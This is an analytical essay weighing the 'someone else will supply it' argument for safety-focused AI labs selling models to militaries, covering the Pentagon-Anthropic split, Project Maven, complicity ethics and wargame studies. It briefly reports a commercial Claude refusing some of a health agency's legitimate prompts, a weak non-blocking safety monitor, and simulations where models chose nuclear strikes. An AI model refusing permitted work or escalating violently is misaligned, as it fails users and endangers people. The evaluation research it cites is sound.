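# Should safety-focused AI labs supply national security customers? An evaluation of the argument

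## The argument and how AI models reach military users

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now buy large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some sellers are safety-focused labs, meaning AI developers that publicly commit to reducing severe risks from AI and spend money on doing so. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the best-known example, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has made similar commitments. Critics and some technology workers object to these sales. Defenders answer that the military will buy AI from someone, and that a careful supplier is better than a careless one. Whether this argument holds depends on facts about the market, the models and the customer, including whether safety-focused labs are more careful than their rivals.

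National security customers are armed forces, intelligence agencies, defense ministries and the contractors that buy for them. The largest is the US Defense Department, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that four developers of leading models held contracts with the department by February 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft also sell AI products for defense. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has pointed out that Palantir, whose software combines and searches military data, has partnered with Anthropic, and that the weapons maker Anduril has a deal with OpenAI.

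### The premises

Anthropic uses the same reasoning to explain why it builds powerful AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's position a "calculated bet". The company's reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the field to developers who care less about safety. That passage is about building AI, so justifying its sale to an army requires further arguments, and executives and officials have made most of them.

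Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The following month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want", according to Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). Both men had an interest in claiming that the government could turn to other suppliers, since Hegseth was pressing Anthropic to give way and Altman was defending a contract that OpenAI had just signed.

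The case for influence is older. In Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018), the company argued that to withdraw from the market "is to reduce our opportunity to engage in the public debate" about responsible use. Put together and stated as strongly as the material allows, the argument has five premises:

1. If the careful lab abstains, meaning that it declines to supply these customers, they will buy a comparable model from someone else.
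2. The careful lab's model does less harm in the same job than the rival's would.
3. The lab keeps some control over use after delivery, through its contract, its technical safeguards or its own staff.
4. Supplying gives the lab influence over how the military uses AI.
5. The side effects of supplying are smaller than these gains. They include damage to the lab's own safety work, a public that comes to see military AI as ordinary, and rivals or foreign states that cut precautions to keep up.

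OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the fullest case by a supplier for the second and third premises. OpenAI wrote that it would run the models only in the cloud, keep full discretion over its "safety stack" (the filters and monitors around a model) and place security-cleared engineers alongside government users. It claimed that these terms gave more protection than any earlier agreement for classified work, including that of Anthropic, its competitor.

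Anthropic's chief executive has given a different reason for selling. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote of the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". On that view, most military use is good in itself, and that is why Anthropic supplies the military. The two reasons are easy to combine in a speech, but they diverge once their premises are quantified.

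### A simple test

Let h_s be the expected net harm from some military use when the careful lab supplies the model, and h_r the expected net harm when a rival does. The baseline for both is a world in which the customer does without such a model. The replacement rate, r, is the share of the lab's military use that other suppliers would take over if it abstained. The term c is the other downsides of supplying minus whatever the lab gains in influence.

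If the lab supplies, the total harm is h_s + c. If it abstains, rivals take over a share r of the use and the rest never happens, so the total is r × h_r. Supplying is therefore better when

h_s + c < r × h_r

The first premise concerns r, the second and third concern the gap between h_s and h_r, and the last two concern c.

Suppose the rival's model would do 100 units of harm and the careful lab's would do 80. If r is 0.9, abstaining leaves 90 units of harm, so supplying is better as long as c is below 10, a tenth of h_r. If r is 0.7, abstaining leaves only 70 units, so supplying is worse even if c is zero. When c is zero, supplying is better only if the careful lab's model is safer by a larger percentage than the percentage of use that would disappear if the lab stayed out.

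The table gives the highest side cost, as a share of h_r, at which the argument still holds. Where the figure is negative, supplying does more harm than not supplying unless the value of the lab's influence exceeds its side costs by at least that amount.

| Replacement rate | Careful lab does 95% of the rival's harm | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
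| 0.7 | −0.25 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

If a lab's model is only slightly safer than its rivals' models, the argument holds only if the lab replaces them almost completely. A small difference in r can therefore decide the outcome, and "someone else will do it" is too vague to separate an r of 0.9 from one of 0.7. A customer that buys from four labs at once makes r harder to estimate, because a new supplier may add to total use instead of displacing a rival. For use that exists only because the careful lab made it possible, r is zero.

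Some military uses probably do more good than harm. Examples may include scheduling truck repairs and finding holes in the army's own networks so that technicians can close them. For such uses, h is negative. Suppose either lab's model would do 100 units of good. If r is 0.9, rivals would deliver 90 of those units without the careful lab, so its participation adds only 10. If r is 0.7, it adds 30. Being more replaceable therefore weakens the lab's case for supplying beneficial uses, even though it strengthens its case for supplying harmful ones.

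In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said "There are other providers" to show that the government could go elsewhere. He also said that officers had told him losing Claude would set them back six or twelve months, perhaps longer, which implies a low replacement rate in the short run. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) implies the same, reporting that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms but that its model, Grok, was not seen as a full alternative to Claude. A low replacement rate is a reason to supply the work if one thinks it is good and a reason to abstain if one thinks it is harmful. Much of the disagreement is about the sign of h, which depends on what one thinks of the wars and the government in question as well as the technology.

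### From the lab to the end user

The route to military users starts with the lab, which may sell its ordinary model or build a special one. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a set of Claude models, for US national security users. Its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says that these models refuse less often when handling classified information and better understand defense documents, relevant languages and cybersecurity data. It also claims that they went through the same safety testing as Anthropic's other models. Askell and colleagues wrote Claude's constitution for the general-access models, and they note that some specialized models do not fully fit it, but do not name them.

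The next party is a company that already has a place inside government systems. It can be a cloud provider, which owns the computers that run the model, or a prime contractor, which holds the main government contract and builds other firms' products into its own. Claude has reached many users through both, inside Palantir's software and on Amazon's infrastructure. The District Court found that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov through such partner platforms since March 2025. It was the partners that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms that say what a customer may not do with a model. A lab can also deal with the Pentagon directly. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to build prototypes, some adjusted using the Pentagon's own data. The agreement was worth up to $200 million, though that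 amount was not guaranteed.

The government then has to approve both the company and the product. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it the Top Secret facility clearance that lets a firm support classified projects. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, authorized Claude under FedRAMP, the federal program for cloud security. The authorization covered FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which the court described as the highest grades for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. These approvals concern data protection and do not establish that a model can reliably perform tasks such as identifying a missile launcher in a photograph.

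Classified work runs on separate networks for different classification levels. Scientific American reported that in late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform cleared up to the "secret" level, which by public accounts made it the first large language model inside classified systems. A person familiar with Claude Gov told Nextgov/FCW that it can also run in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

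The end user is an analyst, planner or clerk who opens an application and may never deal with the lab. One such application is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for the US military, which combines intelligence data and supports targeting. Another is GenAI.mil, a platform for the Pentagon's workforce that Hegseth announced in December 2025. Its first model was Google's Gemini, with ChatGPT and Grok to follow. Hegseth said staff would use the platform to research questions, format documents and analyze video or imagery.

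OpenAI's agreement describes a shorter chain, in which the lab itself keeps running the safeguards around its model. It also rules out "edge" deployment, in which the model runs on a device in the field, such as a drone, instead of in a data center.

### Kinds of use

"Military use" covers jobs with very different stakes, and the values of h and r differ between them. Office work, such as writing summaries, filling in forms and searching regulations, has the lowest stakes. Many suppliers can do it, and a mistake usually wastes time. Intelligence analysis means sorting and translating large amounts of collected material and judging what it shows. An error in an analyst's summary may shape a decision that someone else makes weeks later.

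In January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was less strict than its commercial policy. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations, which attack other people's networks rather than defend one's own.

In targeting support, a system helps people find, rank or check possible targets, and a person approves the strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a court filing that Maven had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the 2026 war with Iran. At that pace, it is unclear how much checking a human approval involves.

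Fully autonomous weapons select and engage targets without human involvement. Amodei distinguishes them from the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, which Anthropic supports. He objects to fully autonomous weapons for now but did not rule them out for the future. He told CBS News that current models are nowhere near reliable enough, and that an army of ten million drones under one person's command would include nobody who could refuse an order.

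Domestic surveillance raises a different problem, because much of it may be legal. Amodei wrote that under current law the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of any person's life, automatically and for a whole population.

Anthropic says it will not permit any customer to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI lists the same two prohibitions and adds high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems. Anthropic does permit targeting support. Amodei said the company accepted "98% or 99%" of what the Pentagon wanted to do, but that figure is a share of use cases, and some may be more harmful than others.

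### What abstaining would involve

A lab that abstained completely would turn down government contracts and forbid prime contractors to resell its models to the military. Some military use would probably continue even then. The District Court noted that defense contractors sell the government products that include Claude or that they built with it, and a lab that sells a general coding tool to those firms cannot easily tell which lines of code end up in a weapon. A lab that is already a supplier also cannot leave immediately. Amodei offered to keep Claude available for as long as it took to move to another provider.

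Most real choices fall between supplying everything and refusing entirely. A lab can exclude certain uses, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do with their red lines. It can also exclude certain customers. OpenAI says that the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before they could use its services. A lab can hold back from classified work until it trusts its safeguards, as OpenAI says it did. Or it can do research without deployment, as Anthropic proposed when it offered to help prototype autonomous weapons in a closed test setting.

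A lab could also sell the standard commercial model and decline to build a military version, but the standard model would be less useful to military customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix.

Supplying AI only for defensive work is perhaps the most attractive of these options and the hardest to enforce. A model that can find flaws in a military's own network can also find them in an enemy's, and the military can use a translated message to protect a convoy or to choose a target.

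Partial supply works only if the customer will accept it. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which prevents the supplier from restricting any legal use of its model. Anthropic refused, and the two sides split in February. Under such a clause, a lab must supply every legal use or none. Suppose either lab's model would do 100 units of good in a beneficial use, while in a harmful use the careful lab's model would do 80 units of harm and the rival's 100, with r at 0.7 for both uses. Supplying the beneficial use adds 30 units of good, and supplying the harmful one adds 10 units of harm. A lab free to choose would supply only the beneficial use. A lab that must supply both still comes out 20 units ahead before side costs, but that gain would disappear if the harmful use were three times as large.

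## Would another supplier fill the gap?

A lab that relies on the argument needs to estimate the replacement rate, because rates of 0.9 and 0.7 can lead to opposite decisions about the same contract. It can use a rough formula from economics and learn from two actual departures. Google left a Pentagon AI program after a staff protest in 2018, and the Pentagon removed Claude from its systems in 2026.

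### A formula for the replacement rate

In the standard model of supply and demand, a supplier's withdrawal makes the product scarcer and pushes up its price. The higher price leads other suppliers to sell more and buyers to buy less. The share of the withdrawn quantity that other suppliers make up depends on which of the two groups responds more strongly:

r ≈ e_S / (e_S + e_D)

Here e_S is the percentage by which the other suppliers increase their sales when the price rises by 1%, and e_D is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. Economists call these numbers elasticities.

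Suppose a lab that sells 100 units withdraws from a market of 10,000 units, where e_S is 4 and e_D is 0.5. A 1% price rise would bring in about 400 extra units from other suppliers and reduce purchases by 50, closing a gap of 450. The gap is only 100, so the price has to rise by just 0.22%. Other suppliers then sell about 89 more units, and buyers go without the remaining 11. The replacement rate is 4/4.5, or 89%.

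The value of r depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities. For r to reach 0.9, suppliers must respond to price nine times as strongly as the buyer does, while a ratio of 7 to 3 gives 0.7. If e_S in the example were 1 instead of 4, other suppliers would not replace a third of the lab's sales.

For military AI, the long-run rate is probably close to 1. Once a developer has trained a model, serving one more customer mainly takes computing capacity, and the price of software is small relative to a defense budget. In the short run, though, only a company with the right clearances can sell to a classified network, and clearances take time to get, whatever the price. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported in mid-February that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, so e_S for classified work was then near zero, and so was r. These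 are rough judgments, because the Pentagon buys AI through a handful of negotiated agreements, which leaves no market price for measuring either elasticity.

The formula also assumes a small supplier among many, but frontier AI has only a few. When one of four developers leaves, the other three gain bargaining power and may charge more or offer less. Besides changing what it buys, the customer can speed up a rival's clearance, pay for a new product or order its staff to switch. The formula also treats a unit of one model as equal to a unit of another, although the models may differ in accuracy and speed. Finally, it compares the market before the withdrawal with the market after everyone has adjusted, and leaves out the months in between.

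### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner, and its algorithms helped detect objects in video from surveillance drones. The company worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, and the arrangement became public in March 2018. Other technology giants had also wanted the contract, according to The Intercept (2019).

Gizmodo (2018) reported that nearly 4,000 employees signed an internal petition asking Google to cancel the contract immediately and take on no military work in future. They demanded a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology", according to Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven*, which also reported about a dozen resignations in May. On June 1, news broke that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Executives had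 played down the deal as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) found that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

According to Lawfare, Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and the Pentagon's Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its Maven work, but the program continued without either supplier.

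Palantir only partly replaced Google, though accounts of the episode often say simply that it did. Palantir began working with the Maven team in 2018, while Google was still under contract, and built a platform for displaying video and the detections made by Maven's algorithms. That prototype became the Maven Smart System. The Next Web (2019), citing Business Insider, reported that by December 2019 Palantir was also building AI to analyze drone video, which had been part of Google's job. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Palantir as the program's main industry partner ever since, with a contract ceiling that passed $1 billion in May 2025. Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* cites a procurement notice showing that the Pentagon has certified the company as the only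 possible supplier of the system.

The replacement rate for the work Google was already doing was therefore close to 1, with no visible gap. The fate of the work Google expected to do later is harder to judge. Google was one of the strongest AI companies in the world in 2018, so its withdrawal may have slowed Maven's spread through the armed forces, though nobody can measure the delay from the outside. Google has since returned to military work. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported on a new Pentagon AI contract and judged that the staff's leverage now appeared limited.

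### Moving the Pentagon off Claude

The Pentagon expelled Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused the "any lawful use" clause, so Anthropic did not abstain by choice. The case is still the best available measure of how quickly a large, determined customer can change models.

On February 27, Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal that would effectively replace Claude with ChatGPT on classified networks, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported. OpenAI later had to amend the deal, and Altman conceded that it had been rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

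The Pentagon found a new supplier within a day, but it could not install the new models nearly as fast. In mid-March its AI chief, Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations against Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The war had begun the day after Hegseth's order, and the military kept using Claude in it (Fortune, 2026).

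Replacing Claude was easier than replacing what people had built around it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026), Maven relied on prompts and workflows that its developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. One official said that staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets. Others were deliberately slow to switch because they expected the two sides to settle.

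Saunders's estimate was too long for most of the work. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified systems had moved to other models. He said that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Hegseth's six months had run out two weeks before Michael spoke. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*), which left staff who had been waiting for Claude to return with little reason to keep waiting.

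The Pentagon then said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. But sources told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven in late September or early October, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's "months ago". On October 11 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a CBS interview that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

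Michael had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar's company sells software that lets customers switch between models, so both had reasons to describe the move as quick and painless. Michael's 90% could also refer to systems, users or volume of work, and the remaining 10% may have been the hardest to replace. But the disagreement with the BBC's sources is about weeks or months, and all of these accounts are compatible with the Pentagon having replaced most of Claude's classified work within about seven months.

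### Were the replacements as good?

Reports of users' opinions conflict. In March, most of the staff and contractors who spoke to Reuters thought Claude was the best model available, and one contractor said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

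Both could be true. Developers release new models every few months, and Michael was comparing recent versions of ChatGPT with a product the Pentagon was phasing out. The people who complained in March had just learned they would lose a tool they knew well. Neither report comes from a test in which the same analysts did the same tasks with each model.

Vincent also quoted an official who pays for Claude privately and does as much work at home in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's setup rather than the replacement models. Users of GenAI.mil could not build agents on it or connect it to their email, which would make any model less useful.

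Suppliers that nobody was trying to keep out also had to wait. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil only on August 31, 2026, more than eight months after its launch, even though the platform was unclassified and both the customer and the sellers were willing.

The move also means that the Pentagon could replace the next supplier to leave faster than it replaced Claude. Michael said that, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". Sankar said that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Developers publish the files of open-weight models for anyone to download and run, so a customer that already has the files can keep using them even if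 the developer objects.

### What leaving prevents and what it delays

In neither case did a military use clearly end for good because a supplier left. Delays are easier to find, and they can be expressed in terms of the replacement rate. Suppose a lab stops supplying on a single day, no one replaces any of its work in the first month, and replacement then grows steadily until it is complete. The table shows the share of the lab's former military use that others take over, averaged over one year and over three years.

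| Replacement complete after | Average over one year | Average over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 18 months | 0.30 | 0.74 |

The first row is close to what the Pentagon managed with Claude, and the second uses the top of Saunders's range. If supplying a harmful use has no other downsides, then over three years with the faster replacement it is better than abstaining only if the careful lab's model does at least 11% less harm than its rivals' models. Over one year with the slower replacement, the model would have to do at least 70% less harm.

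These averages give every month equal weight, but a gap that opens during a war matters much more than one in peacetime. If Anthropic had cut off access on February 27, the gap would have opened a day before the war with Iran. Someone who thought that war unjust could see the timing as a strong reason to leave at once, but it would be a strong reason not to for someone who thought the war just or worried about soldiers losing a tool in the middle of an operation.

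There was almost no gap, because the Pentagon kept Claude running until it had substitutes, and Anthropic had offered to help with the handover. An orderly exit is the responsible way to treat people who depend on a system, but it also does the least to prevent the customer from using AI.

Abstaining may also change the quality of the model the military uses, with effects on harm that are hard to predict. A weaker model might make an unjust campaign less effective, but it might also mistake a school for a barracks more often. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), told Scientific American that she expected the risk of this bias to be slightly higher early in the transition, because users who had learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes would keep looking for those while the new model made different ones.

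Judging from the two cases, r is probably near 1 after about a year for work that the Pentagon already does and wants to continue. It is much lower in the first months, and lower still if the departing lab is the only one with clearance. Neither case provides much evidence about new uses that depend on a capability no rival has yet, so a lab would have to judge how long its lead will last.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

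The argument so far counts harm without regard to who causes it. Many people think it matters who causes it, and that a person should not do something wrong just because someone else would do it otherwise. Philosophers took up this problem in the 1970s, and one of the best-known examples involves weapons research.

Bernard Williams described a chemist called George in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has a doctorate, poor health and small children, and he cannot find work. His wife has to support the family, which strains them all. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the research will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the work with more zeal.

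Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, implies that George should accept the job, because his family gains and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and objected even more to the idea that it was obvious. On the utilitarian view, George is as responsible for what the other chemist does as for what he does himself, and he must give up a commitment he has built his life around whenever other people's plans make that the most efficient course. Williams said George would then lose his integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his deepest convictions.

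George's situation differs from that of a safety-focused lab in two ways. First, he thinks the research is wrong, whereas Amodei thinks most military use of Claude is right. Williams's objection therefore applies only to uses the lab itself condemns. Second, George would do good by taking the job because his reluctance would slow the program down. Labs offer the military their best work, and Anthropic was the first to get a large language model into classified systems. If the work is harmful, a supplier that is more capable than its rivals may speed it up, even if it intends to be careful.

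Anthropic's red lines are closer to Williams's position than to the replacement argument. Amodei said that the government had other providers, but he still refused to permit two uses. If replacement were all that mattered, Anthropic would have had to consider whether it could build autonomous weapons more carefully than xAI would. Its offer to help prototype them in a closed test setting partly fits the replacement argument, but Anthropic would not allow their use in the field.

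Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to counting consequences. His paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) discusses what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover worried that people who follow this principle will sometimes accept a worse result for others to keep their own hands clean. Williams later replied to this kind of charge by arguing that a person who refuses to take part may be thinking about the victims and the act rather than his own virtue.

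However, Glover did not accept the excuse uncritically. He argued that people who say their act makes no difference often forget its side effects, such as the example it sets for others, and confuse a very small difference with none. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week the bandits have qualms, so each takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers again have nothing to eat, but every bandit can say that no villager would have noticed the bean he took. Glover answered that harm too small to notice still counts, and that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total, which equals one lunch.

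For the same reason, a lab whose model makes a small contribution to each of thousands of decisions cannot treat that contribution as zero. But the bandits' excuse is different from the claim that someone else would step in. In Glover's story, nobody else takes the beans that a reluctant bandit leaves on the plates, so the replacement rate is zero. If another bandit would take them, adding up the small harms no longer gives the first one a reason to stop.

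In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for a wrong in which they intentionally take part, even if their own part changes nothing. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, where the city would still have burned if any one crew had not taken part. On this view, a lab that helps to build a targeting system shares responsibility for its misuse, even if xAI would otherwise have supplied it. A supporter of supplying can accept this and still think it right to take part, just as a medic in a brutal army might share responsibility for what the army does and also save lives. Complicity is best treated as one more drawback of supplying, but Kutz's theory does not establish how large it is.

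### If every supplier reasons this way

Suppose four labs each sell the military 25 units of some harmful use. If one lab leaves, the others expand and the total falls only from 100 to 97. The total falls to 90 if a second leaves, to 70 if a third leaves, and to zero if the fourth leaves. The first lab to consider leaving sees that rivals would replace 22 of its 25 units, or 88%, and concludes that it might as well stay. The other three can make the same calculation. All four stay and the military gets its 100 units, even if every lab would have preferred that nobody supply any.

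Each lab's estimate is correct given what the others do, but the others are willing to supply partly because they reason the same way. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody. A lab that accepts this should ask what would happen if every lab with similar doubts refused to supply.

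The answer depends on how many suppliers have no such doubts. If the fourth lab in the example will sell regardless of what the other three do, their joint exit prevents 30 units and leaves the remaining 70 to the least careful company. Whether that is an improvement again depends on how much worse that company's model is. Altman's prediction that some rival would accept any terms implies that there will always be such a lab. Nvidia's published models support his prediction, because no agreement among the commercial labs could withdraw files that are already public.

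A joint exit would also leave the military with its older methods. Sankar said in the same interview that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. He was advertising his own product, but if he is even roughly right, withdrawing AI would slow an air campaign without ending it. That effect would be far larger than any single lab could have by leaving.

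### Experiments on the replacement excuse

Economists have studied whether people behave worse when they know someone else would do the same thing anyway. Much of this research goes back to a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, who gave participants a choice between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. When people decided alone, 45.9% were willing to have the mouse killed for €10. In a market where several buyers and sellers bargained, 75.9% were willing to for that amount or less. One possible explanation is that sellers in a market can think another seller will make the deal if they refuse.

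Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the mouse experiment and found the same difference, but additional treatments showed that repetition accounted for it. People in the market had made their decision many times, while those who chose alone had made it only once. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that being replaceable makes people act less morally.

*The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) directly tested whether people rely on the replacement excuse. Participants could take a selfish action or decline it. In some cases another participant could take the action after a refusal, and in others no one else could. If people rely on the excuse, they should be more selfish when someone else could take the action.

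An earlier version of the study, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported a "clear pattern" in which participants were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place, but only when no social norm marked the action as immoral. The published version says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse that someone else would do it anyway.

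Other experiments suggest that norms do not always hold. *If I don't buy it, someone else will* cites an earlier study by Ziegler and colleagues of markets in which participants could trade several units instead of one. In that study, the replacement excuse explained a complete breakdown of moral standards. The paper also cites earlier experiments outside markets, which suggest that people's use of the excuse depends on whether they believe their own choice will decide the outcome. In a 2020 experiment, Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber tested the effect of that belief by putting participants into groups of eight. If even one member chose the money, all eight of the group's mice died. More people chose the money than when each decided the fate of a single mouse.

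Small payments to volunteers differ greatly from a defense contract, and a company's decision involves lawyers, investors and staff. An experiment also can't show that the excuse is false in a given case, because another supplier might really step in. But the results do give a reason to check who is making the estimate. In the 2017 results, the excuse influenced people only where there was no norm, and there is no settled norm about selling AI to armies, as the protest at Google and the company's later return suggest. A lab with a $200 million agreement at stake would be wise to get its estimate of r from someone with no share in the revenue.

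## Is a safety-focused lab's model safer in military use?

If other suppliers would eventually take over nearly all of a lab's military work, the case for supplying depends on the lab's model doing less harm than theirs would. Let m be the share of the harm from a rival's system that comes from the model's own behavior, as opposed to bad intelligence, hasty officers or an unjust order. Let q be the fraction of that share that the careful lab's model would avoid. Then

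h_s / h_r = 1 − m × q

If the model's behavior accounts for half of the harm and the careful lab's model avoids half of that, the careful lab does 75% as much harm as its rival. Experiments that compare models give some idea of how much of the behavior-related harm the careful lab's model avoids. Evidence about how much of the total harm depends on the model's behavior has to come from real operations.

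### What carries over to military models

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California: it trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it, and binds customers to a usage policy. Claude Gov has much weaker safeguards. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic can see neither the prompts nor the scores. The usage policy is also looser, so most of the remaining protection comes from the model's training.

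Training could make a model safer for military users in several ways. A reliable model summarizes a report without inventing details. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%, so an analyst can use its probabilities to decide when to check its work. A model that resists manipulation ignores instructions an enemy has hidden in a document or on a web page. A model can also be trained to refuse illegal or reckless requests.

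Military customers want models that are reliable, well calibrated and hard to manipulate as much as safety researchers do. Every supplier therefore has a commercial reason to work on these properties, which probably narrows the gap between safety-focused labs and their competitors. But military customers also want fewer refusals, and Anthropic built Claude Gov to refuse less.

The court also found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. They use prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the model's answers with people's. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The government conceded, in the lawsuit over its ban on Anthropic's products, that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. That concession was about sabotage and is not evidence that Claude is safer than its rivals. Public comparisons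 have to use models that anyone can buy.

### Simulated wars

An early comparison, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), put eight copies of the same model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and ran ten simulations per model in each of three scenarios.

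In the scenario that began without a conflict, the average score was 4.4 for Meta's Llama 2, 4.8 for Claude 2, 9.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 20.9 for its older GPT-3.5. The gap between the two OpenAI models was more than twice the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 2.

These models are long obsolete, but the study also directly tested the effect of training. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, while the finished GPT-4 took no nuclear actions. Some of the improvement may come from learning to follow instructions. But every major developer now does this kind of training, so it does little to distinguish safety-focused labs from the rest.

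In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model forecast its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, compared with 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. It also threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 64% of its games, about twice as often as the others. But Claude never started an all-out nuclear war. Gemini did so once on purpose, and GPT-5.2 reached that level twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated its already extreme moves. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

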